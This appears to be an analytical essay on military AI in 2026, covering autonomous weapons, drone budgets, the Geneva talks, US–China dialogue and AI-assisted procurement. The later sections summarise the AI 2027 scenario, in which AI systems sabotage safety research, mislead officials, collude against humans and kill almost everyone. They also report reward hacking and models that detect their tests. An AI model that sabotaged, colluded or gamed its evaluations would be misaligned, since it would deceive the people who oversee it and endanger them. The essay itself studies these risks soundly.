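An *autonomous weapon*, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person who activates it may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. Some autonomous weapons do not use AI, and many military drones are not autonomous, because a remote pilot chooses the target and decides when to fire. The United States and China are both developing autonomous weapons that use AI, and diplomats in Geneva have spent more than a decade discussing limits. Checking compliance with such a limit would be more like inspecting a biological laboratory than counting missile silos, because a satellite can photograph a drone but not the software that determines whether it needs a pilot.

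### American drones and AI

Through its Replicator initiative, the Biden administration set out to buy thousands of drones cheap enough to lose, mainly for use in the Pacific. According to Breaking Defense (2026), a Pentagon office called the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group has since taken over Replicator. The group works with companies to test drones and the software that coordinates them.

In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress to raise the group's budget from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion in one year. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) called this apparently the largest such increase for any defence programme or office. The comparison exaggerates the growth, because some of the money was probably in other accounts before. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request brought together oversight of all uncrewed systems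 for the first time, including training and maintenance.

The Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, requested $1.45 trillion in total for fiscal year 2027, 44% more than the year before (*FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book*, 2026). Of that, $350 billion depended on Congress passing a separate spending bill, and the drone and AI programmes relied heavily on that bill.

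| Requested for fiscal year 2027 | Total | Assumes the separate bill | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous and remotely operated systems | $54.0 billion | $39.2 billion | $14.8 billion |
| Defences against drones | $20.6 billion | $14.4 billion | $6.2 billion |
| AI and command networks | $58.5 billion | $46.0 billion | $12.5 billion |

About three quarters of this money therefore depended on the separate bill. Without it, drones would get less than the $16.2 billion that the Pentagon wanted for its new missile submarines and the industry that builds them. Officials told DefenseScoop (2026) that the full amount would be the Pentagon's largest investment so far in drones and counter-drone weapons. The $39.2 billion would cover several years and pay for factories as well as drones.

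The policy behind these purchases is a memorandum that Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, signed on January 9, 2026, in which the Department of War (2026) announced seven projects. One of them, Swarm Forge, pairs elite military units with technology companies to find and test new ways of fighting with AI and against it. Another, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for tasks ranging from planning campaigns to "kill chain execution" (the steps between finding a target and striking it). Troops are to get the latest commercial AI models within 30 days of their public release, and a board that meets monthly can waive any internal rule that causes delay.

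Hegseth wrote that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memorandum gives no estimate of either risk.

It also requires contracts for AI services to allow "any lawful use", which soon led to a dispute with one supplier, the AI company Anthropic. According to Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, Anthropic refused to license its models for mass domestic surveillance or for fully autonomous lethal weapons, at least until it could be sure that the weapons would not misfire on civilians or friendly soldiers. On February 27 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred it from defence work, and reached an agreement with a rival, OpenAI.

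OpenAI's national security chief said that its models would run only in the cloud and so could not go directly into weapons. This does limit their use, because a drone that has lost its radio link cannot reach a data centre. But a model in the cloud could still choose targets for a weapon that stays connected. The episode also suggests that a company's refusal does little to restrain a government that can find another supplier the same day.

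### What outsiders know of Chinese purchases

The best evidence on China comes from its army's requests to suppliers. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology analysed thousands of these requests, dating from 2022 onwards. According to Hiebert's summary of the findings, the Chinese military is building prototypes of AI systems that can pilot uncrewed combat vehicles, track ships, respond to cyberattacks, and identify and strike targets on land, at sea and in space.

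A request for a prototype is evidence of what an army wants to try, but much weaker evidence of what it will field or in what numbers. American analysts confused the two when they forecast Soviet missiles in 1957, and analysts could easily make the same mistake with Chinese drones. Chinese state television adds to the risk. A July 2025 broadcast showed real armed robot dogs in combat drills, while a more recent one showed only a computer rendering of an orbiting mothership that launches drones and missiles.

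Official Chinese statements emphasise caution. In October 2024 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs told the United Nations that weapon systems using AI should remain under human control. This position may be consistent with the procurement requests, since a person could approve each strike that such a system proposes. But it commits China to very little unless somebody defines human control.

### How each side describes the other

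Hegseth's memorandum calls military AI a race and speaks of staying ahead of "AI-enabled adversaries" without naming any. The Department of War's budget book, however, lists deterring China as the second of four aims, after defending American territory. President Donald Trump has said of relations with China that "whoever wins AI wins", as the scholar Erica Lonergan notes in a War on the Rocks article, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026).

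An opinion article in the state-run Chinese newspaper Global Times calls the American programme a "reckless arms race". Its author, a researcher at a Chinese institute, accuses the Pentagon of weakening its commitments to responsible AI and links AI-guided targeting to an American strike that killed children at an Iranian school. The author says China does not seek absolute military advantage, but mentions no Chinese weapons. The article isn't an official statement and doesn't openly argue for Chinese arms purchases, but a reader who accepted its account of American intentions would see good reason for them.

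Each account contains some truth. The Pentagon published a strategy for dominance in military AI, and the Chinese military is trying to automate the finding and striking of targets. Both accounts leave out how their own side's programme looks from the other capital, just as Acheson left out how NATO looked from Moscow. Hegseth wrote "speed wins" to hurry his own officials, but the phrase would also help any Chinese officer who wanted a larger budget for drones. Soviet generals used American research on germ weapons in much the same way.

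### Is it an arms race?

Paul Scharre sees a competition over which military can absorb AI fastest, and puts AI at roughly 1% of American defence spending. Its share of the $1.45 trillion request for 2027 could be 1%, 4% or 8%, depending on what counts as AI. Counting $58.5 billion as AI spending gives 4%, but $46 billion of that is for computing infrastructure over several years. The remaining $12.5 billion is about 0.9% of the request, and part of it goes to command networks. Adding all the drones brings the total to nearly 8%, though many of those drones will have pilots.

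Wallace's threshold for an arms race was real growth of more than 10% a year in total military spending. American defence spending easily passes it, with a rise of 17% between fiscal years 2025 and 2026 before adjusting for inflation, and the new request would add another 44%. It is harder to show that both countries' spending is growing this fast because of their rivalry. Much of the new American money is for ships, aircraft, missile defence and minerals, and procurement requests don't show how fast Chinese spending on autonomous weapons is growing.

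Some evidence also points to Chinese motives unrelated to the United States. The Georgetown researchers suggest that Chinese leaders want AI partly because they distrust their own officers. More than half of the top officers have lost their posts since 2022. That distrust would give Xi Jinping a reason to automate even if the Americans had no drones, so this part of the Chinese build-up would fall outside Huntington's definition of an arms race.

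Scharre's description fits the software well, because private companies develop the models and the Pentagon's 30-day rule is about adopting them quickly. It fits less well with the plan to spend tens of billions of dollars on drones and the factories to make them, because that is a traditional arms build-up.

### Why assessment is hard

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December 2025 draft from the expert group that runs the Geneva talks, gives a working definition of autonomous weapons as weapon systems that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. In September 2026 the group's chair explained, according to an automatic United Nations transcript, that the test is what a system can do, not what it was designed for. A system that selects its own targets from all the tanks in an area, for example, meets the definition, but one that attacks a particular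 formation that soldiers have picked out may not.

This definition covers a drone with an autonomous mode even while a pilot is flying it. That is sensible, because otherwise a state could exempt a whole fleet by assigning pilots to it. But the definition doesn't help anyone check which drones it covers. Two drones from the same production line can look identical even if only one has the software to attack by itself, and the owner can install that software on the other one later. The American strategy is meant to make such changes easy. Under it, programme managers must design systems with replaceable components and send out updates "faster than the enemy can adapt".

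Inspectors could in principle examine the software, but they would then learn what the weapon looks for in a target, and therefore how to hide from it. They would also have to return after every update. At the September meeting, Turkey's delegate stated for the record that nothing in the text should require a state to share source code or training data. The trade-off between transparency and security is probably as severe here as it was for biological weapons.

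Watching the weapons in use does not reliably show how autonomous they are either. A drone that keeps attacking after its radio link fails may be autonomous, or it may be controlled through a fibre-optic cable. Anews notes that public information does not always show how much people were involved in a given attack. RBC-Ukraine reports that operators in Ukraine increasingly assign a task to a group of machines instead of piloting each one. Manufacturers there expect people to keep making the decision to strike. An outsider would struggle to tell whether the person approving those strikes was considering each one or just pressing a button every few seconds.

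Even a supplier may not know how an army uses its product. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did not know what part, if any, the company's model had played in the strike on the Iranian school. A rival government would have even less chance of finding out.

A treaty could count weapons by type, as SALT II did, and treat every drone of a model as autonomous once anyone had seen one of them attack without a pilot. The parties would have to agree on how to recognize such an attack from outside, and the rule would also cover vast numbers of drones that people still fly.

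States would also have little time to respond. Soviet silos took well over a year to build, but an update that makes drones autonomous might reach a fleet in days. A cautious planner would therefore treat every drone the rival owns as potentially autonomous. Similar caution led McNamara's planners to justify a large number of weapons.

### The Geneva talks

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

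Many of the arguments have been about definitions. In *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) report that China and the United States, along with Israel and Russia, insisted on keeping the word "lethal" in the description of the weapons. Most other states wanted to drop it, because whether anyone dies depends on how an army uses a weapon, and the word might exempt weapons that only injure people or damage property. India, Japan and Singapore wanted the description to cover only systems that identify, select and engage a target, partly to exclude ordinary guided missiles. Bruun and colleagues see these as disputes about how much a future agreement should cover.

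In December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, to call for work on the text to continue "with a view to future negotiations". The United States voted against the resolution, having supported a similar one a year earlier, and China abstained.

The expert group agreed on its text in September 2026, according to Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*. RBC-Ukraine reported that the American and Russian delegations had by then spent about 15 hours proposing changes and had removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike. The group left open whether the text should become law. Its draft report recommended only that the convention's review conference endorse the text and decide how to continue, according to a UN transcript.

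That conference opened in Geneva on November 16. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding treaty within a year. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), summarising a report in The Guardian, says Russia led the opposition and stalled from the first day. American delegates looked for a compromise but would not accept a binding treaty. South Korea, Japan, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany also preferred a non-binding agreement, and some delegates argued that existing law was enough.

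Early on November 21, the conference agreed to spend two more years trying to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) quotes a campaigner who said this postpones the problem. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, considered it a "significant achievement" because the experts may now recommend a binding protocol. Both descriptions are fair. The decision does not oblige any state to give up, limit or declare a weapon. The laws of war still apply, so an army that uses autonomous weapons must distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm.

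China's position is hard to read. It was among the states that said they supported a new protocol or were willing to have one. A year earlier, however, its Ministry of Foreign Affairs had said it favoured negotiating a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature", after agreement on definitions and scope. Under a consensus rule, China can block negotiations until it accepts that those conditions have been met. Its support may be sincere, or it may carry no risk for China because Russia and the United States can be relied on to object, and nobody can tell which until those two states stop objecting.

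Non-binding agreements have done no better. At a 2024 summit in Seoul on responsible military AI, the United States signed a declaration and China did not. At the next summit, in Spain in February 2026, neither country signed, nor did Russia or Israel. The states that want a treaty could write one without the great powers, as others did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, but it would bind only the states that joined.

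### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The two governments have made the most progress on limiting AI's role in the use of nuclear weapons. According to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment*, China declined in September 2024 to sign the Seoul declaration, which included a pledge to keep people in control of nuclear weapons, and the White House had already disclosed that Beijing would not make such a commitment. Two months later, President Joe Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

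Leaving the decision to use nuclear weapons to a person is the easiest promise for either state to keep. Neither gains much by letting a computer start a nuclear war, so the situation resembles the assurance game. Perhaps it is even easier than that, since each state would probably keep a person in charge whatever the other did. The statement covers only the final decision, so AI could still interpret the warning signals and draw up the options from which a president has a few minutes to choose.

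Before Xi's visit to the White House in September 2026, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of national security incidents involving AI. Lonergan quotes both sides' accounts of the visit. The United States announced a communication channel for incidents and a dialogue on "super intelligence", the administration's term for advanced AI, with an exchange due by November. China said that the two countries could continue their dialogue and that AI "must be kept under human control".

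Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, during the week of the Geneva conference. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but did not describe any. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. In Geneva, American delegates cited the leaders' discussion of human control but still resisted a treaty that might have required it.

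| Date | What the parties announced | What it obliges them to do | How anyone could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons | Keep a person in that decision (a political promise) | No agreed means |
| September 2026 | A US–China dialogue and an incident channel | Talk, and set up the channel | Each side would notice if the other stopped answering |
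| November 2026, Geneva | Two more years of work on an instrument | Continue the talks | Not applicable |
| November 2026, Shenzhen | Oral remarks on guardrails and human control | Nothing in writing | No agreed means |

### Confidence-building and its limits

Lonergan argues that the dialogue and the incident channel resemble *confidence-building measures*, voluntary steps such as the Cold War hotline that help rivals understand each other and make accidents less likely to escalate. The dialogue and the channel are not arms control, because they would not slow either country's work on AI or change the balance of power between them, and they include no verification or enforcement.

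The September arrangements do seem to be confidence-building measures, which makes them easier to defend. A secret build-up would not mean that an incident channel had failed, because the channel was never meant to prevent one. Its usefulness depends on whether each side believes the other's messages. If an American drone attacked a Chinese ship because of a software fault, Washington would call it an accident, but it would say the same after a deliberate attack. A history of honest messages about smaller incidents would help. The nuclear statement goes slightly beyond confidence-building, since it identifies something that neither side should do.

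Others would like the two governments to go further. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* gives an American and a Chinese perspective on steps both countries could take on acceptable uses of AI in national security. Robin Geiss, who directs the UN's disarmament research institute, considers a global convention unrealistic for now. Yang (2026) reports in *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall* that Geiss suggested a moratorium on crossing certain technical thresholds, which scientists would define, and hoped that Washington and Beijing would take it up.

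The idea resembles the pledge that Fermi and Rabi proposed in 1949, but it would be harder to check. A laboratory can cross a threshold in software without anyone outside noticing, which was not true of a hydrogen bomb test.

### Would limits favour the less scrupulous side?

Mark Tsagas writes in a Newswav article, *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI*, that governments want to restrict military AI responsibly but commonly worry that a less conscientious enemy could exploit the limits they accept. This is a strong argument against limits where cheating is hard to detect, as it was with biological weapons, and also worthwhile. An army might gain a great deal from drones that keep fighting under jamming and need only one operator for a whole group.

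But software also makes it easier to respond to a violation. A state that keeps its drones under human control could develop autonomous software and store it. If a rival broke the agreement, the state could update its own fleet about as fast as the rival had. A state that held back alone would then do much better than the payoff of 0 in the first section's games, although a surprise attack might do serious damage first. The stored software would itself raise suspicion. It would also be hard to reconcile with a ban on the capability, and Geneva's working definition is about capability. A limit on use would let states store the software, so wary states may find it easier to accept, even though it would be no easier to verify.

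Some limits are worth having even if a rival ignores them, such as human control of nuclear weapons and a rule against weapons that are likely to hit friendly soldiers. The spread of the technology gives the great powers another selfish reason for restraint. The UN's human rights office has warned that autonomous weapons could become increasingly available to armed groups and criminals unless states prohibit them. A similar fear counted against germ weapons in 1969, but Nixon's advisers also doubted that those weapons were much use, whereas few American or Chinese officers seem to doubt the usefulness of drones.

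### The four questions

Each side hoped to field more weapons per soldier and to keep them working when the enemy jammed their radio links. Each feared that the other would adopt AI faster. Chinese leaders may also have wanted to rely less on officers they distrusted.

Chinese officials could read American budgets and strategy documents, while Americans had to infer Chinese plans from procurement requests and propaganda. Neither side could easily tell whether a given drone was autonomous.

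A software update could make piloted drones autonomous within days, though a rival with similar drones and software ready could respond about as quickly. A rival that first had to build a fleet, or the factories to produce one, would need much longer.

Officials and officers did most of the planning, and technology companies helped them test what they might buy. The American strategy also calls for AI agents that help plan campaigns.

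## AI systems that plan and buy weapons

The Pentagon has started using AI to help buy weapons as well as operate them. *Delegated acquisition* is the use of AI systems to plan, choose, buy, design or build military hardware on a state's behalf. So far American officials have mostly delegated sorting and paperwork, and people still choose the products and sign the contracts. Some researchers expect governments to delegate much more. Rivals would then have to assess a government's AI systems as well as its officials to judge whether it would refrain from arming.

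### Four degrees of delegation

| Degree | What the AI system does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Compares products and puts them in order | Set the criteria, choose and pay |
| Drafting | Writes requirements and contract documents | Decide what to ask for, check the text, pick the supplier |
| Deciding | Chooses what to buy, how much and from whom | Set a budget and general aims, perhaps approve the result |
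| Designing and building | Designs the hardware or software and runs its production | Set general aims, supply the labour that machines can't |

An army does not have to adopt these in order. It could let an AI agent write an entire program while officers make every decision about its purpose.

Ranking is the most limited of the four, but it can still affect whether a state chooses restraint. W. G. Nicholson's 1903 memorandum on the Seistan railway left out the option of neither side building. Similarly, an AI system that officials ask to rank radars is unlikely to suggest buying none, or offering the other side a limit, unless they ask it to consider those options.

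### What American officials have delegated

The clearest case of ranking comes from Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which the Pentagon set up in 2025 to coordinate defences against drones. In September 2026, companies demonstrated their products for the task force at a month-long exercise called Falcon Peak. *How AI agents are informing JIATF-401’s procurement plans after Falcon Peak* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the task force put the results in a database, where AI agents search and compare them. Its director, Brigadier General Matthew Ross, can question the database in plain English. He gave the example of asking for every radar tested in the past ten years that could detect small drones one to four kilometres away and cost no more than $15,000, ranked by performance.

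Ross expected to make decisions and awards after the exercise in "days, not weeks". He also warned that the answers are only as good as the data. The Pentagon's common test standards for this equipment date from 2026, so testers may have measured older products differently. A ranking that covers ten years could therefore look more exact than it is.

The US Army uses AI to help draft the package of documents that officials must assemble before awarding a contract. The package sets out what the government is buying and how the purchase complies with the law. It can run to hundreds of pages, and contradictions in it can confuse bidders and lead to formal protests and delays. According to *Army AI prototypes speed up acquisition, enable faster capability delivery*, an article from the US military's news service, DVIDS, new tools can cut this work from weeks to hours, and sometimes to minutes.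 Three contracting centres began testing the tools in January 2026.

That figure comes from the people promoting the tools, and the evidence behind it is slight. The office that proposed them had used one to produce two supply contracts. It now wants the software to fill in a complete request for bids. It has also proposed two tools for source selection (choosing among the bidders) and expected the Army's small-business research programme to fund them. These would move the software from drafting documents towards making decisions. Patrick Colleran, who directs acquisition management in the office, said "We're not removing humans from the loop". He also said speed was appealing because an army that had to fight tonight would need a lot of equipment quickly.

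The largest count of AI agents comes from the Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies the American forces with fuel, food and spare parts. *‘Digital employees’ are coming to the Defense Logistics Agency* (Konkel, 2026) reports that nearly 200 "agentic-AI bots" already run autonomously there. This figure probably overstates the change, because ten months earlier *LEAD-ing the future of logistics* (Molinaro, 2025) counted nearly 200 automations at the agency and described them as robotic process automation, an older kind of software that typically follows fixed steps. Together those automations saved an estimated 300,000 hours of work a year, or about 1,500 hours each, which is less than one clerk's working year. In March 2026 the agency was still exploring the concept of a "digital employee", according to *DLA's Adarryl Roberts Discusses AI/ML in Agency's Digital Transformation* (Collins,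 2026). The 200 agents may therefore partly be the older programs under a new name, though the agency could also have upgraded or replaced some of them.

These older bots do clerical work. *Bot boost*, an agency release on EIN Presswire, describes bots in the agency's weapons support branch that notify suppliers, write reports and retrieve proof of delivery. They processed 75,000 records and saved 18,000 hours, or about 14 minutes a record. The agency's chief information officer, Adarryl Roberts, has cautioned that "Not every problem is an AI problem", according to Mahoney (2026) in *DLA CIO discusses logistics, where AI potential meets reality*.

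AI agents have advanced furthest in designing and building software. *The Make-or-Buy Line has Moved* (Green, 2026) describes an Army pilot that gave a few hundred soldiers and civilians access to such agents. Green used them to build a searchable database of purchasing laws and regulations, equivalent to about 60,000 pages. The work took two weekends, less than 20 hours of his attention and about $1,700 of computing. A standard government cost model estimated that the same job would take 6,000 to 7,000 hours of engineering, or about a year for four developers, and cost $840,000 to $1.2 million.

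The real saving is probably smaller, because cost models of this kind base their estimates of effort largely on the number of lines of code, and nobody paid a team to build the same thing for comparison. But even if it was a tenth of the estimate, one person could do in five or six weeks what would otherwise take four people a year. A database of regulations isn't a weapon, but the program that lets a drone fly without a pilot is also software, and Green thinks the Pentagon could build nearly all its software this way. The Pentagon's current policy is to look first for a commercial product, then for one it can modify, and to develop something new only as a last resort.

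People, not these systems, decide what to buy. Congress approves the funding, officials define the need and set limits such as Ross's $15,000, and contracting officers award the contracts.

### Less testing, and little evidence from China

Officials can catch a bad recommendation only if they have an independent way to judge it. In *The Business of Military AI*, a Brennan Center for Justice report, Toh and Ayoub (2026) write that the Pentagon has "sharply curtailed" its central efforts to test major weapons and assess the risk to civilians, while Pete Hegseth has pushed for faster purchases. Suppliers own much of the software, so the Pentagon may lack the data it needs to monitor performance. Technology executives also have a growing say in how the Pentagon buys and tests the kind of products they sell. As an example of what can go wrong, Toh and Ayoub cite autonomous drones that American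 start-ups sent to Ukraine, which made errors, were hard to repair, and failed against fairly basic jamming.

The counter-drone task force now measures every product against the same standards. According to CNAS's working paper on AI in national security, *Off Target* (2026), the defence authorisation law for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing AI models and the intelligence agencies to set standards for testing models before they buy them. These rules may improve the tools that rank weapons, but they do not replace tests of the weapons themselves.

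There is much less public evidence about Chinese practice. CNAS reports that the Chinese military has been looking to build large language models into its command and intelligence systems, but that is a different use from purchasing. The procurement requests that Georgetown University researchers analysed show what the Chinese army wants to buy, but not how it chooses. A request drafted by an AI system might look the same as one written by a clerk. American planners could easily assume that China has delegated at least as much to AI as they have.

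### AI 2027: delegation taken to the extreme

In AI 2027, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025, the United States and China let AI systems plan, design and build their forces. The group presents it as one concrete possibility, and compares guessing the strategy of AI systems more capable than people to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player. The scenario describes in unusual detail how restraint could fail if governments delegated everything to AI, but it isn't evidence that any of this will happen.

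By August 2027 in the story, an American company called OpenBrain uses AI to do much of its AI research. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, is two months behind and has half as much computing power. Chinese officials fear losing and want an arms control treaty, but their approaches to American diplomats fail. American officials have considered how a treaty might work, and note that large data centres are easy to detect, but they would rather increase their lead. They also ask the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese data centres.

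In September OpenBrain's newest system, Agent-4, turns out to be *misaligned*, meaning that it pursues aims its makers did not intend. When researchers add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some safety research, which suggests that the system has been sabotaging the work. Because the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is close behind, a committee of company and government officials votes 6 to 4 to keep using it. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, to protect its own interests.

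In November, China's leader offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a pause. He fears that American AI could bring down his government, and his experts have frightened him by arguing that AI systems may be misaligned. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president why he should stop while he is winning, and the race continues.

By 2028 Agent-5 is a trusted adviser to most senior American officials. It convinces the military that China is using AI to build new drones, missiles and interceptors and to prepare for a nuclear first strike. It promises to supply weapons within a few months that can resist whatever China produces, and the generals put aside their reluctance to remove people from the decisions. The Chinese AI makes the same case about the Americans in Beijing, although the two systems have already agreed to support each other's interests against the humans.

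Both governments then create special economic zones in which AI acts as central planner and officials waive regulations. American investors put in trillions of dollars. Workers take detailed instructions from Agent-5 through phones and augmented-reality glasses. Some of the new factories make consumer goods and some make weapons, but most of the capacity is used to expand production further. By the end of 2028, the zones produce a million robots a month.

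The authors suppose that this robot economy could double in about a year, compared with roughly 20 years for today's economy. One of their reference points is a modern car factory, which produces its own weight in cars in less than a year. The comparison is loose because a car factory doesn't produce the machine tools, chips and power supply that a new factory needs.

In the scenario, both countries are full of new weapons by 2029, when their AI systems propose a treaty. Each country will replace its AI with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, meant to serve the interests of both. The arrangement could work without trust because the replacement is gradual. If one side cheats when it is 30% complete, that side has to fight the 30% of its own infrastructure that already enforces the treaty, along with all of its rival's. Once the replacement is mostly complete, each country's own machines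 will search for any data centres it has hidden.

The replacement goes ahead under international monitoring, and the arms race ends. But the two AI systems have designed Consensus-1 to carry out a bargain they made with each other, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons. The monitors can confirm which program is running on the chips but not what it will eventually do. Arms control monitoring had a much milder form of this problem in 1972, when satellites could count missile silos but not the warheads inside.

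In AI 2027's other, better ending, outside researchers help OpenBrain build a system whose reasoning people can follow, and a small committee of officials and executives controls it. China's AI is still misaligned but weaker, so the United States bargains with it, promising it resources in deep space in return for its cooperation.

In AI 2027, people start the arms race. American officials turn down one Chinese approach and the president rejects another before Agent-5 has told the generals anything about Chinese weapons. AI 2027 adds that the plot would still work if Agent-5 were only as persuasive as an ordinary corporate lobbyist. This seems right, since Agent-5 mostly tells officials what they already believe. Its warnings also become true, because each country builds the weapons that the other feared. In the Soviet biological programme, too, the people who promoted the weapons could make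 claims about what the Americans were doing, and hardly anyone could contradict them.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote a forerunner of this story in 2021. In his version, automated systems buy an army from automated contractors. Nobody understands the army, and no country can stop alone without becoming militarily irrelevant. The systems mostly try to make sure that nothing ever looks wrong, and eventually people can't tell whether a factory is making goods or weapons.

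### How delegation could weaken restraint

If AI speeds up purchases, states have less time to respond to cheating. A simple extension of the detection game shows when this matters. Suppose a breakout takes *L* months to produce a dangerous advantage and the rival needs *R* months to respond. The rival must then notice it within the first *L* − *R* months. If it notices at a steady rate *r* per month, its chance of catching the cheat in time is

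*d* = 1 − e^(−*r*(*L* − *R*)).

If *L* = 24, *R* = 12 and *r* = 0.1, the rival has 12 months to notice and *d* is about 0.70, above the 1/2 that restraint required in the original game. If AI halves both *L* and *R*, the rival has only six months to notice, *d* falls to about 0.45 and the agreement fails, even though both sides have sped up by the same proportion. But if AI instead cuts six months of paperwork from each side's programme, the rival still has 12 months and *d* doesn't change.

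The Army's drafting tools are harmless, since they remove paperwork and a rival could have them too. They also save little time compared with how long weapons take to make. Roberts says that some parts for weapon systems take two to five years to procure, produce and deliver, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026). Cutting six weeks from two years saves about 6%. With software, most of the time goes into development, which Green's agents shortened, so a ban on a type of military software would leave much less time to react if a rival broke it.

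Rapid growth like that in the AI 2027 scenario would be even more dangerous. A secret head start of six months puts a country less than 2% ahead of its rival if both countries' factories double their output every 20 years, but 41% ahead if they double it every year. At the faster rate, waiting six months to confirm a suspicion would be very risky.

When a state delegates to an AI system, its rival has to worry about the system's reliability as well as its speed. In the assurance game, a state should hold back only if it thinks its rival is at least two-thirds likely to do the same. Suppose A is 80% sure that B's government wants to hold back, which is enough for A to hold back too. Now suppose A also sees a 20% chance that B's AI system would lead that government to arm anyway, by misjudging or misreporting a threat. A's estimate of the chance that B holds back falls to 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64,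 so A should arm even though neither government has become more hostile.

A could ask to examine B's system, but the transparency–security trade-off applies here too, because A would then learn how B judges threats and perhaps how to fool the system. An AI model is easier to test than a general, since anyone with a copy can run it through thousands of imaginary crises, as researchers have begun to do with commercial models. The results would reassure A only if the model behaved in a real crisis as it did in the tests.

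### The buyer may not know either

The government that uses the system has much the same difficulty. CNAS distinguishes misalignment from ordinary unreliability. In 1991 a timing error in the software of a Patriot missile battery made it miss an incoming missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. Engineers can trace a fault like that through the program's rules, but not in a neural network, the kind of program behind most advanced AI, because its behaviour comes from as many as trillions of numbers learned in training.

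A misaligned system may get better at doing the wrong thing as it becomes more capable, whereas an unreliable one usually improves. A misaligned system can also pass its tests for the wrong reasons. CNAS describes a robot arm that people trained to grasp objects by watching it through a camera and rewarding success. The arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping the object. In another experiment, a program learned to reach a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a course. When researchers moved the coin, the program went to the right-hand end anyway.

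Military buyers could run into both problems even if the AI is not scheming. If officials reward a purchasing agent for recommending products with good test scores, it may come to favour products that suppliers have built to do well in tests. If planners train an adviser on war games in which more weapons always help, its advice will seem sensible until restraint is the safer choice. CNAS similarly worries about systems that learn to succeed tactically without regard for escalation.

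More testing helps less if a model can detect the tests. In some of Anthropic's 2025 evaluations, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of suspecting a test more than 80% of the time, compared with less than 10% for its predecessor. When researchers suppressed the parts of the model associated with that suspicion, it misbehaved more. CNAS notes that the worst behaviour had so far appeared in artificial experiments, not in ordinary use.

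Military use may make misalignment more likely. War produces situations that training did not cover, and enemies will try to create them. Developers usually train models to be honest and harmless. Teaching a model to be honest in general is easier than teaching it what an army wants, which is to deceive the enemy, keep secrets from some of its own users and help to use force, but never deceive its commanders.

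CNAS accepts the urgency behind the memorandum in which Hegseth ranked the risk of moving too slowly above the risk of "imperfect alignment". But it argues that how far armies trust AI will increasingly limit what they can do with it, so the advantage will go to the side whose systems are dependable. If officials believed this, competition would give them a reason to be careful. They might still favor speed, because its benefits are visible in the next budget, while the benefits of care may take years to appear.

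CNAS recommends buying from at least two independent developers, so that one model can check another, and running exercises that assume a model is working against its operators. Both seem sensible, though in AI 2027 the American and Chinese systems collude even though they come from rival developers. CNAS also wants cryptographic methods that would let a developer prove how it trained a model without revealing trade secrets. The United States could use such proofs to reassure other countries. They might ease the trade-off between transparency and security, but a rival that knew how a developer had trained a system would still have to guess what the system would do.

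### Factories, signatures and better advice

Delegating this work to AI may not change much soon, mainly because factories, materials and budgets still limit how fast most arms programmes can move. Most of the Pentagon's drone request for 2027 depended on a separate bill in Congress, and no AI purchasing agent could change that. Bureaucracies are also slow to adopt even paperwork tools. The Army funded its prototype drafting tools in September 2024 and began testing them at its contracting centres 16 months later.

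Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's authors, acknowledges that sceptics expect regulations and the time needed to build factories to limit AI's effect on the economy. In the scenario, governments waive the regulations and convert existing factories, as the United States and others did during the Second World War. This is a fair answer about regulations, but it is less convincing about parts that take years to make, unless AI can also find quicker ways to make them.

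Requiring people to sign the contracts, which defenders of the new tools can cite as a safeguard, may not give those people much control. In AI 2027, Agent-5 needs permission for its main decisions, but the authorities almost always give it. Toh and Ayoub warn that soldiers may become too willing to accept the targets that AI suggests, and purchasing officers could do the same with products. How often officers reject the top-ranked product, and whether they can explain why, would be a better measure of control than the signature. Officers can probably check a ranking of cheap radars against the test data, but advice on how many missiles the country will need in ten years is much harder to check because no test can settle it.

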